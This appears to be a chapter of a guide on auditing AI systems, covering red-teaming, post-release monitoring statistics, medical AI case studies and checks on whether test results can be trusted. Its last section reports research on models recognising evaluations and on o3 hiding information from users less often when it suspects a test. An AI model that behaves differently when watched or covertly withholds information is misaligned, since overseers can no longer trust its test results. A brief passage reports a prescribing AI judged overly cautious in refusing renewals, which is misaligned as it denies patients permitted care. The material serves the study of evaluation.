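In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises on models from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover or what to report. Only three of the six had led to published examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers accepted that red-teaming can be valuable, but argued that the way companies and governments presented it, as a cure for every risk, comes close to security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

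The charge is fair when a company announces that experts attacked its system but leaves out the terms of the test, the findings and the fixes. It does not apply to a reproducible failure, because anyone with access can check it. Kaur also rejects the broader conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless, and argues that testers should calculate in advance which claims a result could support.

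Later proposals give red-teaming a more limited role. Majumdar and colleagues call it a small part of a more complete set of tools and recommend pairing it with other tests. They also want red teams to examine the whole system and the decisions behind it, starting with whether the task needs AI at all. They say companies should track each finding, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problems, and they warn that red-teaming without these steps is only for show.

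For the screening tool, pairing could start with the two attacks the first team found. The company can add them to the tests it runs after every change, so that it notices if a new prompt or model brings the weaknesses back. It can also search last year's 20,000 applications for similar text. This would give a minimum count of applicants who had already tried these attacks, which cannot be estimated from the red team's success rate.

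## Monitoring after release

Tests before release use applications that a tester chose or collected. Once the screening tool is in use, the logistics company can examine the applications it actually receives and what the tool does with them.

### What a company can collect

The tool's log is the easiest source of evidence to collect. It might show that the tool marked 19% of applications "interview" last month and 12% this month, but it wouldn't show which figure was closer to correct.

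For that, recruiters have to reread a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's marks. The sample must include declined applications, because nobody reads those otherwise.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. For example, a depot manager might report that the tool declined every applicant over a weekend because the job description was blank. Auditors can rarely estimate a failure rate from such reports, since most people affected never write in.

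The company can also watch for changes in the applications without knowing the right answers. In the earlier example, the tool did worse on scans, so a rise in scans from 5% to 40% of applications would more than triple its error rate. A program can count scans every day and warn the company before recruiters have reread any applications. However, errors can rise even when the applications stay the same, for instance when the supplier updates the model.

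### NIST's six categories

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the screening tool.

| Category | Question | Example for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The error rate in a monthly sample |
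| Operational | Does its infrastructure provide a steady service? | The share of files the tool fails to open |
| Human factors | Are its outputs clear and useful to people? | How often recruiters overrule an "interview" mark |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Applications containing text like the red team's |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | The impact ratio for each group |
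| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether other employers' tools, built on the same model, decline the same people |

The report acknowledges that the categories overlap. It also found that people who monitor functionality mostly want better methods, while those who monitor compliance are less sure what to measure.

### Setting the alarm

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats the auditing of released systems as a statistical problem. The auditor has only noisy, incomplete data from which to judge the risk that the system has broken a requirement. A company therefore needs to decide in advance how bad the data must look before somebody acts.

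In this invented example, the screening tool had an error rate of 3% at release, and recruiters check 500 random decisions a month. They should find about 15 wrong. If the rate rises to 4%, they should find about 20. But the monthly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 3.8

Even if the error rate is still 3%, recruiters will find 20 or more wrong decisions in about 12% of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a change. Over six months they check 3,000 decisions and should find about 90 wrong if the rate is 3%, or 120 if it has risen to 4%. At 3%, they would find 120 or more only about 0.1% of the time.

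The choice of threshold is a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes:

| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 3% | Chance of an alarm if it is now 4% | Chance of an alarm if it is now 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more wrong in a month | 12% | 53% | 98% |
| 25 or more wrong in a month | 1% | 15% | 85% |
| 110 or more wrong in six months | 2% | 84% | Almost 100% |

A threshold of 25 a month would catch a sudden doubling of errors quickly, but would take six or seven months on average to catch a rise to 4%. The six-month total detects small rises better, but a company that looked only at that total could miss a serious failure for half a year.

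A cumulative sum, a method that factories have long used, carries evidence over from one month to the next. If *x* is the number of wrong decisions this month, the running score *S* is

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − 17.5)

The 17.5 is halfway between 15 and 20. At the old error rate, most months pull the score back towards zero. At 4%, it climbs by about 2.5 a month. Suppose recruiters find 19, 22, 18 and 21 wrong decisions in four successive months. The scores after each month are 1.5, 6, 6.5 and 10, so an alarm set at 10 would go off in the fourth month, although no single month reached 25. This rule gives false alarms about as rarely as the threshold of 25, but detects a rise to 4% in four or five months on average.

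The sample is less informative about the company's main claim, which concerns strong applicants. If a fifth of applicants are strong, as in the functional test, 500 random decisions include only about 100 of them. If the share of strong applicants the tool wrongly declines doubled from 3% to 6%, the sample would contain about six such cases a month instead of three.

### Who acts on an alarm

Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that the plan for responding to an anomaly is often unclear. The logistics company could decide this in advance. If recruiters find 20 wrong decisions, they check another 500 decisions from the same month. If they find 25, or the running score reaches 10, the head of recruitment has recruiters read every declined application until programmers find the cause. The plan should also cover who may switch the tool off, who reconsiders the applicants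 it wrongly declined, and whether the law requires a report to a regulator.

An auditor should ask to see past alarms and what people did about them. With a threshold of 20, the company should see about three false alarms in two years, and the chance of seeing none is only about 5%. A record with no alarms may therefore mean that recruiters skipped reviews or judged the tool's decisions too kindly.

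### What monitoring misses

The right answer often comes late or never. The company may need a year to learn whether a new employee is good at the job, and it will never learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. It has to use recruiters' judgements instead, despite their faults as an oracle.

People also under-report. Suppose the tool wrongly declines 400 strong applicants a year. They can't know that a recruiter would have interviewed them, so perhaps 1%, or four people, complain. If eight complain the next year, the tool may have become worse, or a newspaper article about it may have prompted more people to complain. Public records of AI incidents have similar problems. Rao and colleagues report concerns that these records depend heavily on news coverage and that each incident database uses its own criteria.

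The harm may already have happened by the time an alarm goes off. The company receives about 10,000 applications in six months, so a rise in the error rate from 3% to 4% causes about 100 extra wrong decisions in that time. The company can invite those applicants to a late interview if the vacancy still exists, but hospitals often have no similar remedy.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, a hospital records software company, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

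The best-known outside check was published in 2021. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with records of who developed sepsis during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

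*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so a good result at one hospital did little to predict the result at another.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems after each had switched to it. The old version kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. A company that wants to change its screening tool's model could do the same. At each site, they set the alert threshold so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

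| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. But about three-quarters or more of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis, and the threshold that worked at one site would have been badly wrong at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

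These figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The results also depend on how researchers count alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each high score separately, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one that was right, so they would probably start to ignore the alerts.

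Epic says that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Monitoring had found the problem, but not every hospital acted on the evidence.

### Recalls of medical AI

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and does not have to test it prospectively on people. Tracking failures in use is therefore an important check on these devices.

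*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of those recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

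*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of other devices (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of manufacturer. Missing information about clinical studies was also among the factors most strongly associated with recalls.

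This is a good reason to test devices on patients before release, although it doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, since manufacturers that skip clinical tests may be careless in other ways. Devices with clinical studies are also recalled. In an earlier count, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found 43 recalled devices, 13 of which had reported clinical studies.

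Recall counts also depend on somebody noticing the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that more hospitals use their devices, which gives faults more chances to appear. An unsafe device can go without a recall if few people use it or nobody checks it.

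A clean record also does not show that a device helps anyone. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that there is very little evidence that these devices benefit patients.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying a form of monitoring that loosens as evidence builds up. In a one-year pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from approved topical treatments. For certain conditions, called "hard stops", such as pregnancy or severe acne, the system must block the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor.

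Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

| Patients | What a physician does | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Common errors, before they reach a patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | Less common errors and early side effects, after patients have the treatment |
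| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Large changes in the error rate, after some delay |

Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports 500 patients in the second stage alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two physicians approving each prescription at first, and monthly audits of at least 10% of cases in the last stage. An auditor should rely on the signed agreement, which the state publishes.

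According to the state's office, a company can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hundred patients may not provide that many cases, and they are too few to establish that the true agreement rate is at least 95%. If physicians agree on 96 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%, and even with 99 agreements its lower end would be just below 95%. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach at least 95 agreements out of 100 about 18% of the time.

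The evidence about hard stops may be weaker still. If two of the first 100 applicants are pregnant, the stage tests the pregnancy stop only twice. Simulated patients are a better way to check it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's medical adviser as saying the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The value of those tests depends on how many cases involved hard stops and who judged the results.

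With 96% agreement after 500 patients, the interval would be about 94% to 97%, so the true rate could still be below the 95% limit. Showing that a rate of 96% exceeds the limit takes about 1,500 cases. If none of the 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as 0.6%.

The last stage may be slow to detect a decline. Suppose the system treats 50 patients a week and a physician checks five of them. If the disagreement rate doubles from 4% to 8%, then after half a year, halfway through the pilot, the physician will have found about 10 disagreements instead of five, which is only just enough to distinguish the increase from chance.

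The numbers are therefore large enough to catch frequent mistakes, but too small to justify the next stage by themselves. The stronger justification is that a wrong acne cream usually does little lasting damage. The same 100 patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill one wrongly treated patient in 200. The state also requires companies to report a severe reaction or critical failure within 24 hours. Such a report pauses automatic prescribing and brings back physician review of every case.

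Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect oracle. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two physicians had agreed with 97% of the recommendations. Under a 95% minimum, the system would fail by the first count and pass by the second, so the rule for counting agreement has to be set in advance.

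When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic said it could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the 91% and 97% figures would then apply to an older version, and the company would need new evidence for the additional approvals.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since tightened one of the pilot's conditions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, which might have included very few for some kinds of drug. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions.

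## What happens when several kinds of test are run on one system

In two research projects, researchers ran several kinds of test on the same AI systems, which allows a direct comparison between the kinds. NIST tested a group of chatbots with scripted prompts, red teams and ordinary users. A team led from the University of Oxford measured how well language models handled medical scenarios on their own, and then how well people did with help from the same models.

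### NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on ARIA's pilot, ARIA 0.1, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks. A TV guide had to discuss a series without giving away later events, a meal planner had to respect the user's diet, and a travel adviser called Pathfinder had to stick to facts.

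These harmless tasks stand in for more serious ones. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses a plot twist in place of dangerous information, such as details of harmful biological materials.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. The last was a field test, in which ordinary people use a system under observation. For the meal planner, the levels looked like this:

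| Level | What the tester does | What NIST wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | Sends prompts written in advance, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease | Does the application work as its developer claims? |
| Red-teaming | Tries to get a recipe that contains a forbidden ingredient | How many harmful outputs can testers produce, and under what conditions? |
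| Field test | Plans a meal around their own diet, for as long as they like | What do people encounter in regular use, how do they see it and what would they do next? |

Annotators then read each conversation and answered fixed questions about it, such as whether the application had broken one of its rules by giving forbidden information or withholding permitted information. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

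### The scoring tree

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the pilot combined all these answers in a "measurement tree". Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. The tree then summarises the numbers in four steps:

1. For each question, it combines the answers from different conversations.
2. It combines the questions into one score from annotators and one from users.
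3. It averages those two scores to give a score for each level of testing. Scripted tests have no users, so the annotators' score stands alone.
4. It takes the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

The first two steps use the mean, except for some field-test answers, where they use the median (the middle value). For example, annotators scored the field tests of one application, the TV guide B, at 3.58 and its users scored them at 5.00. The mean is 4.29, which is also B's overall score because its other two levels scored lower.

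NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications:

| | A (travel) | B (TV) | C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The three tests' scores fall in a different order for each system. Red-teaming gave the highest score for A, the field test for B and the scripted test for C. A company that ran only the scripted test would have seen the lowest of the three scores for A and B, and the highest for C.

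The columns cannot be compared because each describes a different application doing a different task, so C's 6.30 does not show that it is riskier than A. The 6.30 is also not a fail, because NIST sets no thresholds, according to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*.

Taking the highest level is a cautious rule. If the tree averaged the levels instead, C would score 4.16, and two moderate results would partly offset a bad one. But the highest score may be the least reliable. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores behind C's 6.30 come from small samples.

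Smaller choices in the tree can also change the result. B's users gave it 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on a fourth and 0.0 on a fifth. The median of these scores is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. Using the mean instead at that one step would lower B's field-test score to 3.46, just below its red-team score, and make red-teaming B's riskiest level. An auditor who receives a combined score like this should ask for the scores that went into it and recalculate it using another reasonable rule.

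### Why the levels disagreed

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for C's poor result in the scripted test. Field testers may have missed problems that annotators spotted, C may struggle with single automated prompts, or the scripted prompts may not resemble what people really ask.

The published scores are evidence that the first reason isn't the main one. Annotators also read the field-test conversations, and they answered the same five questions about both tests. Their scores average 6.30 for the scripted test and 2.84 for the field test, so the gap is almost as large when annotators judge both.

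The prompts look like a plausible cause. NIST lists eight for the meal planner. One asks whether cheese should be among the ingredients but doesn't name a dish, so an application that received it alone could not answer sensibly. Another asks for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which is closer to an attack than a normal request.

B's results disagree in a different way. Its field testers gave it middling scores for helpfulness and completeness, but the lowest possible risk score, 0.0, for revealing spoilers. Annotators scored its rule-breaking in the field tests at 3.26. The spoiler and rule-breaking scores could both be right if B broke its rules by withholding permitted information, so that users saw no spoilers but also learned little about the series. An auditor could not confirm this from the scores alone, but could check it by reading the conversations.

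All of these differences could also be partly due to chance. The scripted test has only three prompts for the TV guide and five for the travel adviser, because Schwartz and colleagues intended it as a brief check on applications that developers had already tested thoroughly. The user scores come from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Seven annotators did all the labelling, and most categories of question had only two. When NIST asked them whether an application had broken a rule, 15% of their answers in the main set were "unable to determine".

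The pilot did not measure how uncertain its scores were, so Greenberg and colleagues regard the trees as better for describing a single system than for ranking several. For an auditor, the pilot is good evidence that the three levels of testing can produce different results, but weak evidence about which level usually finds the most risk.

### Medical advice with and without people

The Oxford-led study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, is much larger and changes fewer things at once. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having one of ten common health problems. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

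Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

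The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran another version in which GPT-4o played the patient. The scenarios and the answer key stayed the same:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

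People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group did.

In the transcripts of conversations with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. They often missed it because the person had left out important symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and 16 began with incomplete information. In 7 of those, the person added more symptoms later.

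The rest of the loss came after the model replied. The models suggested about two conditions in a typical conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

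The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The results for choosing a course of action are not affected, because each answer was a single option.

Tests that were easier to run did not predict the problem. The researchers collected 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using the model got that scenario right.

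Simulated patients were not much better as a guide. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one, while real people varied much more. The researchers also fitted a line to see whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for real people. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point rise among simulated patients went with a 10-point rise among real ones. The slopes for choosing a course of action were 0.20 to 0.33, depending on the model, and those for naming conditions were all slightly below zero.

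Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. The Oxford researchers cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which language models only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### Newer medical systems

The Oxford team collected its data in autumn 2024, and current models are far more capable. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

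MAI-DxO runs several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that much of the system's improvement comes from stronger underlying models. It also notes that the physicians compared with MAI-DxO worked alone, and that the comparison left out specialists and teams, who would usually handle such cases.

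These results show that AI can now diagnose simulated cases much better than a generalist working alone. They do not show whether the gap in the Oxford study has closed, because no member of the public took part. Real people may forget to mention a symptom, and they have to understand the diagnosis and act on it. The simulated cases also involve a different task, naming a rare disease rather than deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance.

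The gap might be smaller for MAI-DxO because it asks its own questions. The Oxford researchers argue that AI for patients needs this skill, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Asking questions might reduce the loss at the start of a conversation, but people could still ignore or misunderstand good advice at the end. The most direct check would be to repeat the Oxford study with current systems and real people.

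Microsoft is also working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a hospital study. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the study will compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors. That would add real patients, but agreement with doctors would not show how well patients manage when they use such a system by themselves.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two tests of one system disagree, an auditor should first check whether chance could explain it and whether the system changed between the tests. If neither does, there are four other places to look:

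| What differs | Example | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Application C scored worse on scripted prompts than in real conversations | Separate the results by type of input, then weight them by the mix in real use |
| Users | Models named a relevant condition far more often alone than people did with their help | Use the test with real people for claims about what happens to people, and the other to locate the fault |
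| Oracle | Two automated judges read the same replies from two models under attack and disagreed about which was weaker | Have one group of judges rescore cases from both tests under one written rule |
| Property measured | B's typical user saw no spoilers but did not find it especially helpful | Keep both results and attach each to its own claim |

Auditors can easily invent an explanation after seeing the results, so they should test it by changing one thing at a time. The prompts, the people and some of the questions all differed between ARIA's three levels, so C's result is still hard to explain. The Oxford researchers kept the scenarios and the answer key fixed, so they could trace most of the gap to the conversations.

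The screening tool illustrates this, again with invented numbers. In the functional test, the tool got 45 of 1,500 applications wrong (3.0%). It got 27 of the 225 scanned applications wrong (12%) and 18 of the other 1,275 (1.4%). A year later, one recruiter checked 500 random decisions and judged 30 to be wrong (6.0%). At the old rate, the recruiter should have found about 15, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. According to the log, the model, prompt and code had not changed.

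The auditor next looks at the inputs and finds that scans now make up 30% of applications, up from 15%. At the old error rates for each type, the tool should get about 4.6% of applications wrong (0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 1.4%). The increase in scans therefore explains roughly half of the rise in the error rate.

The oracle also changed, from a single recruiter's verdict to the majority view of three recruiters in the functional test. The auditor asks three recruiters to reread all 500 applications without seeing the earlier verdicts, and a majority of them judge 24 decisions (4.8%) wrong. The single recruiter was stricter, which accounts for another 1.2 points of the difference. The remaining 0.2 points could easily be chance.

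There is now no sign that the tool has become worse at reading either scans or other applications. But the company can no longer show that the error rate is below its 5% limit, because the 95% interval around 4.8% runs from 3.2% to 7.0%. Averaging the original 3.0% and 6.0% would have given 4.5%, which would have appeared to meet the limit and hidden both causes.

A difference in users calls for another kind of check. The tool marked 270 of the 300 strong applicants "interview", or 90%. Suppose recruiters then read those 270 applications at their normal speed in a field test and invite only 216, so that 72% of the strong applicants get an interview. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes what happens to applicants. Comparing them also shows that repairs should start with the recruiters' review, where 54 strong applicants were turned down, since a perfect model would recover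 at most the 30 whom the tool declined.

Tests that measure different properties may give different results without contradicting each other. A red team can find a trick that changes the tool's marks even though the functional test finds few errors, because the random sample may contain nobody who used the trick. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reality Check* using red-teaming to identify failures and then field testing to measure how widespread they are in regular use. The auditor could give recruiters a batch of applications, some containing the trick, and count how many of the weak applicants who used it are still invited to an interview.

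## How an auditor checks that a test result can be trusted

When two test results disagree, the auditor knows that something needs explaining, but a single good result gives no such warning. In the invented logistics example, suppose the company hands over a one-page summary of its functional test, in which the screening tool got 45 of 1,500 applications wrong, or 3.0%. The auditor has to find out how the company got that figure.

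### Was the tested version the one in use?

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest a cryptographic check that a company released the same model its evaluators tested. The usual method is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. The logistics company can record the hashes of its code and prompt on the day of the test, and the auditor can compare them with the hashes of the files on the live server.

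This doesn't work for the rented language model, because the company has no copy of it, and the supplier may update the model without changing its name. The auditor can check indirectly by resubmitting old applications and comparing the new marks with the recorded ones. In the functional test, about 15 of 1,000 marks changed when the tester submitted the same file twice. If the auditor resubmits 1,000 applications and 40 marks differ, something has probably changed, since ordinary variation would rarely produce more than 23 differences.

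A claim that a released model is safe needs test results from the final version. A dangerous ability found in an earlier version is still a useful warning. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and the final candidates for launch.

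### Did the company report every run?

In this invented example, the company says it ran the functional test once, but the supplier's invoice shows 9,000 model calls from the test account that month, enough for six tests of 1,500 applications. If the tool's true error rate were 5%, the best of six tests would typically show about 4.3% by chance. The extra calls may have an innocent explanation, such as bug fixing, but the auditor should ask for the results of all of them. The invoice is good evidence because it comes from outside the company and was not written to persuade an auditor.

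A company can also choose among analyses of the same data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers can tell how uncertain the estimate is only because METR published the range.

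A summary can include every test and still mislead through its wording. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

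### Can someone else repeat the test?

To repeat the functional test, the auditor needs the application files, the recruiters' judgements, the scoring rule, the prompt, the model's settings and every reply the model gave. The auditor can recalculate the 3.0% exactly from the saved replies, and any difference points to a mistake in the scoring. The saved replies are also the only way to check the result if the supplier withdraws the model.

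The auditor can then test the tool on a fresh sample of 1,500 applications. Two such samples can easily differ by chance. With a standard error of 0.44 percentage points for each, the difference will usually be less than

1.96 × √2 × 0.44 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

An error rate of 3.9% on the fresh sample would be consistent with the original 3.0%, but a rate of 5% would need an explanation.

### Who ran the test, and who could change the report?

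If the company's programmers ran the test, the auditor should look most closely at the decisions they made after seeing the results, such as leaving out files the tool couldn't open. If an outside firm ran it, the auditor should check whether the contract lets the company choose the test cases, delay the report or edit it. Comparing the firm's first draft with the final version can show what changed. In the functional test, for example, the tool declined 10% of the strong applicants, and a company with editing rights might have asked the firm to drop that figure.

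An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still need its permission to work, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have provided access and free use of their models.

### What access did the tester have?

Owotogbe and colleagues describe three forms of access. With black-box access, auditors can send inputs to the system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the inside of the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and runs the system, such as code, documents, data and internal test results. The five kinds of test need different forms of access:

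| Kind of test | With black-box access alone | What white-box access adds | What outside-the-box access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Not possible | Little, because these tests check the code around the model | The code, which the test requires |
| Functional test | Possible | Clues to why the model made an error | Real applications to sample from, and records of earlier runs |
| Bias test | Paired tests | Experiments on the cause, such as editing activations | Group comparisons from the log |
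| Red-team test | Possible, by trial and error | Stronger attacks, and estimates of very rare failures | The prompt and code, which suggest where to attack |
| Monitoring | Occasional checks with test applications | Warning signs inside the model as it runs | Logs, complaints and recruiters' corrections |

The logistics company can give its auditor everything in the last column, but only the supplier can give white-box access to the model. The auditor's report should state this limit, because readers might otherwise assume that someone had examined the model itself.

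Companies often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Gomez and colleagues propose giving each auditor only the access the job requires. General auditors would read policies and records on the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators would examine model weights and detailed red-team logs in a "clean room", a computer environment with no outside network and no way to copy files. The company could also limit how long evaluators have access and how many queries they send. OpenAI did this when the evaluation group Apollo Research examined the private reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Later readers can also use a clean room's log to see which evidence the evaluators opened.

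### When a model recognises the test

A language model may pick up clues that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 and a simple human baseline reached 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

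Auditors have a problem if a model recognizes a test and then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, researchers trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately hiding information from a user. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

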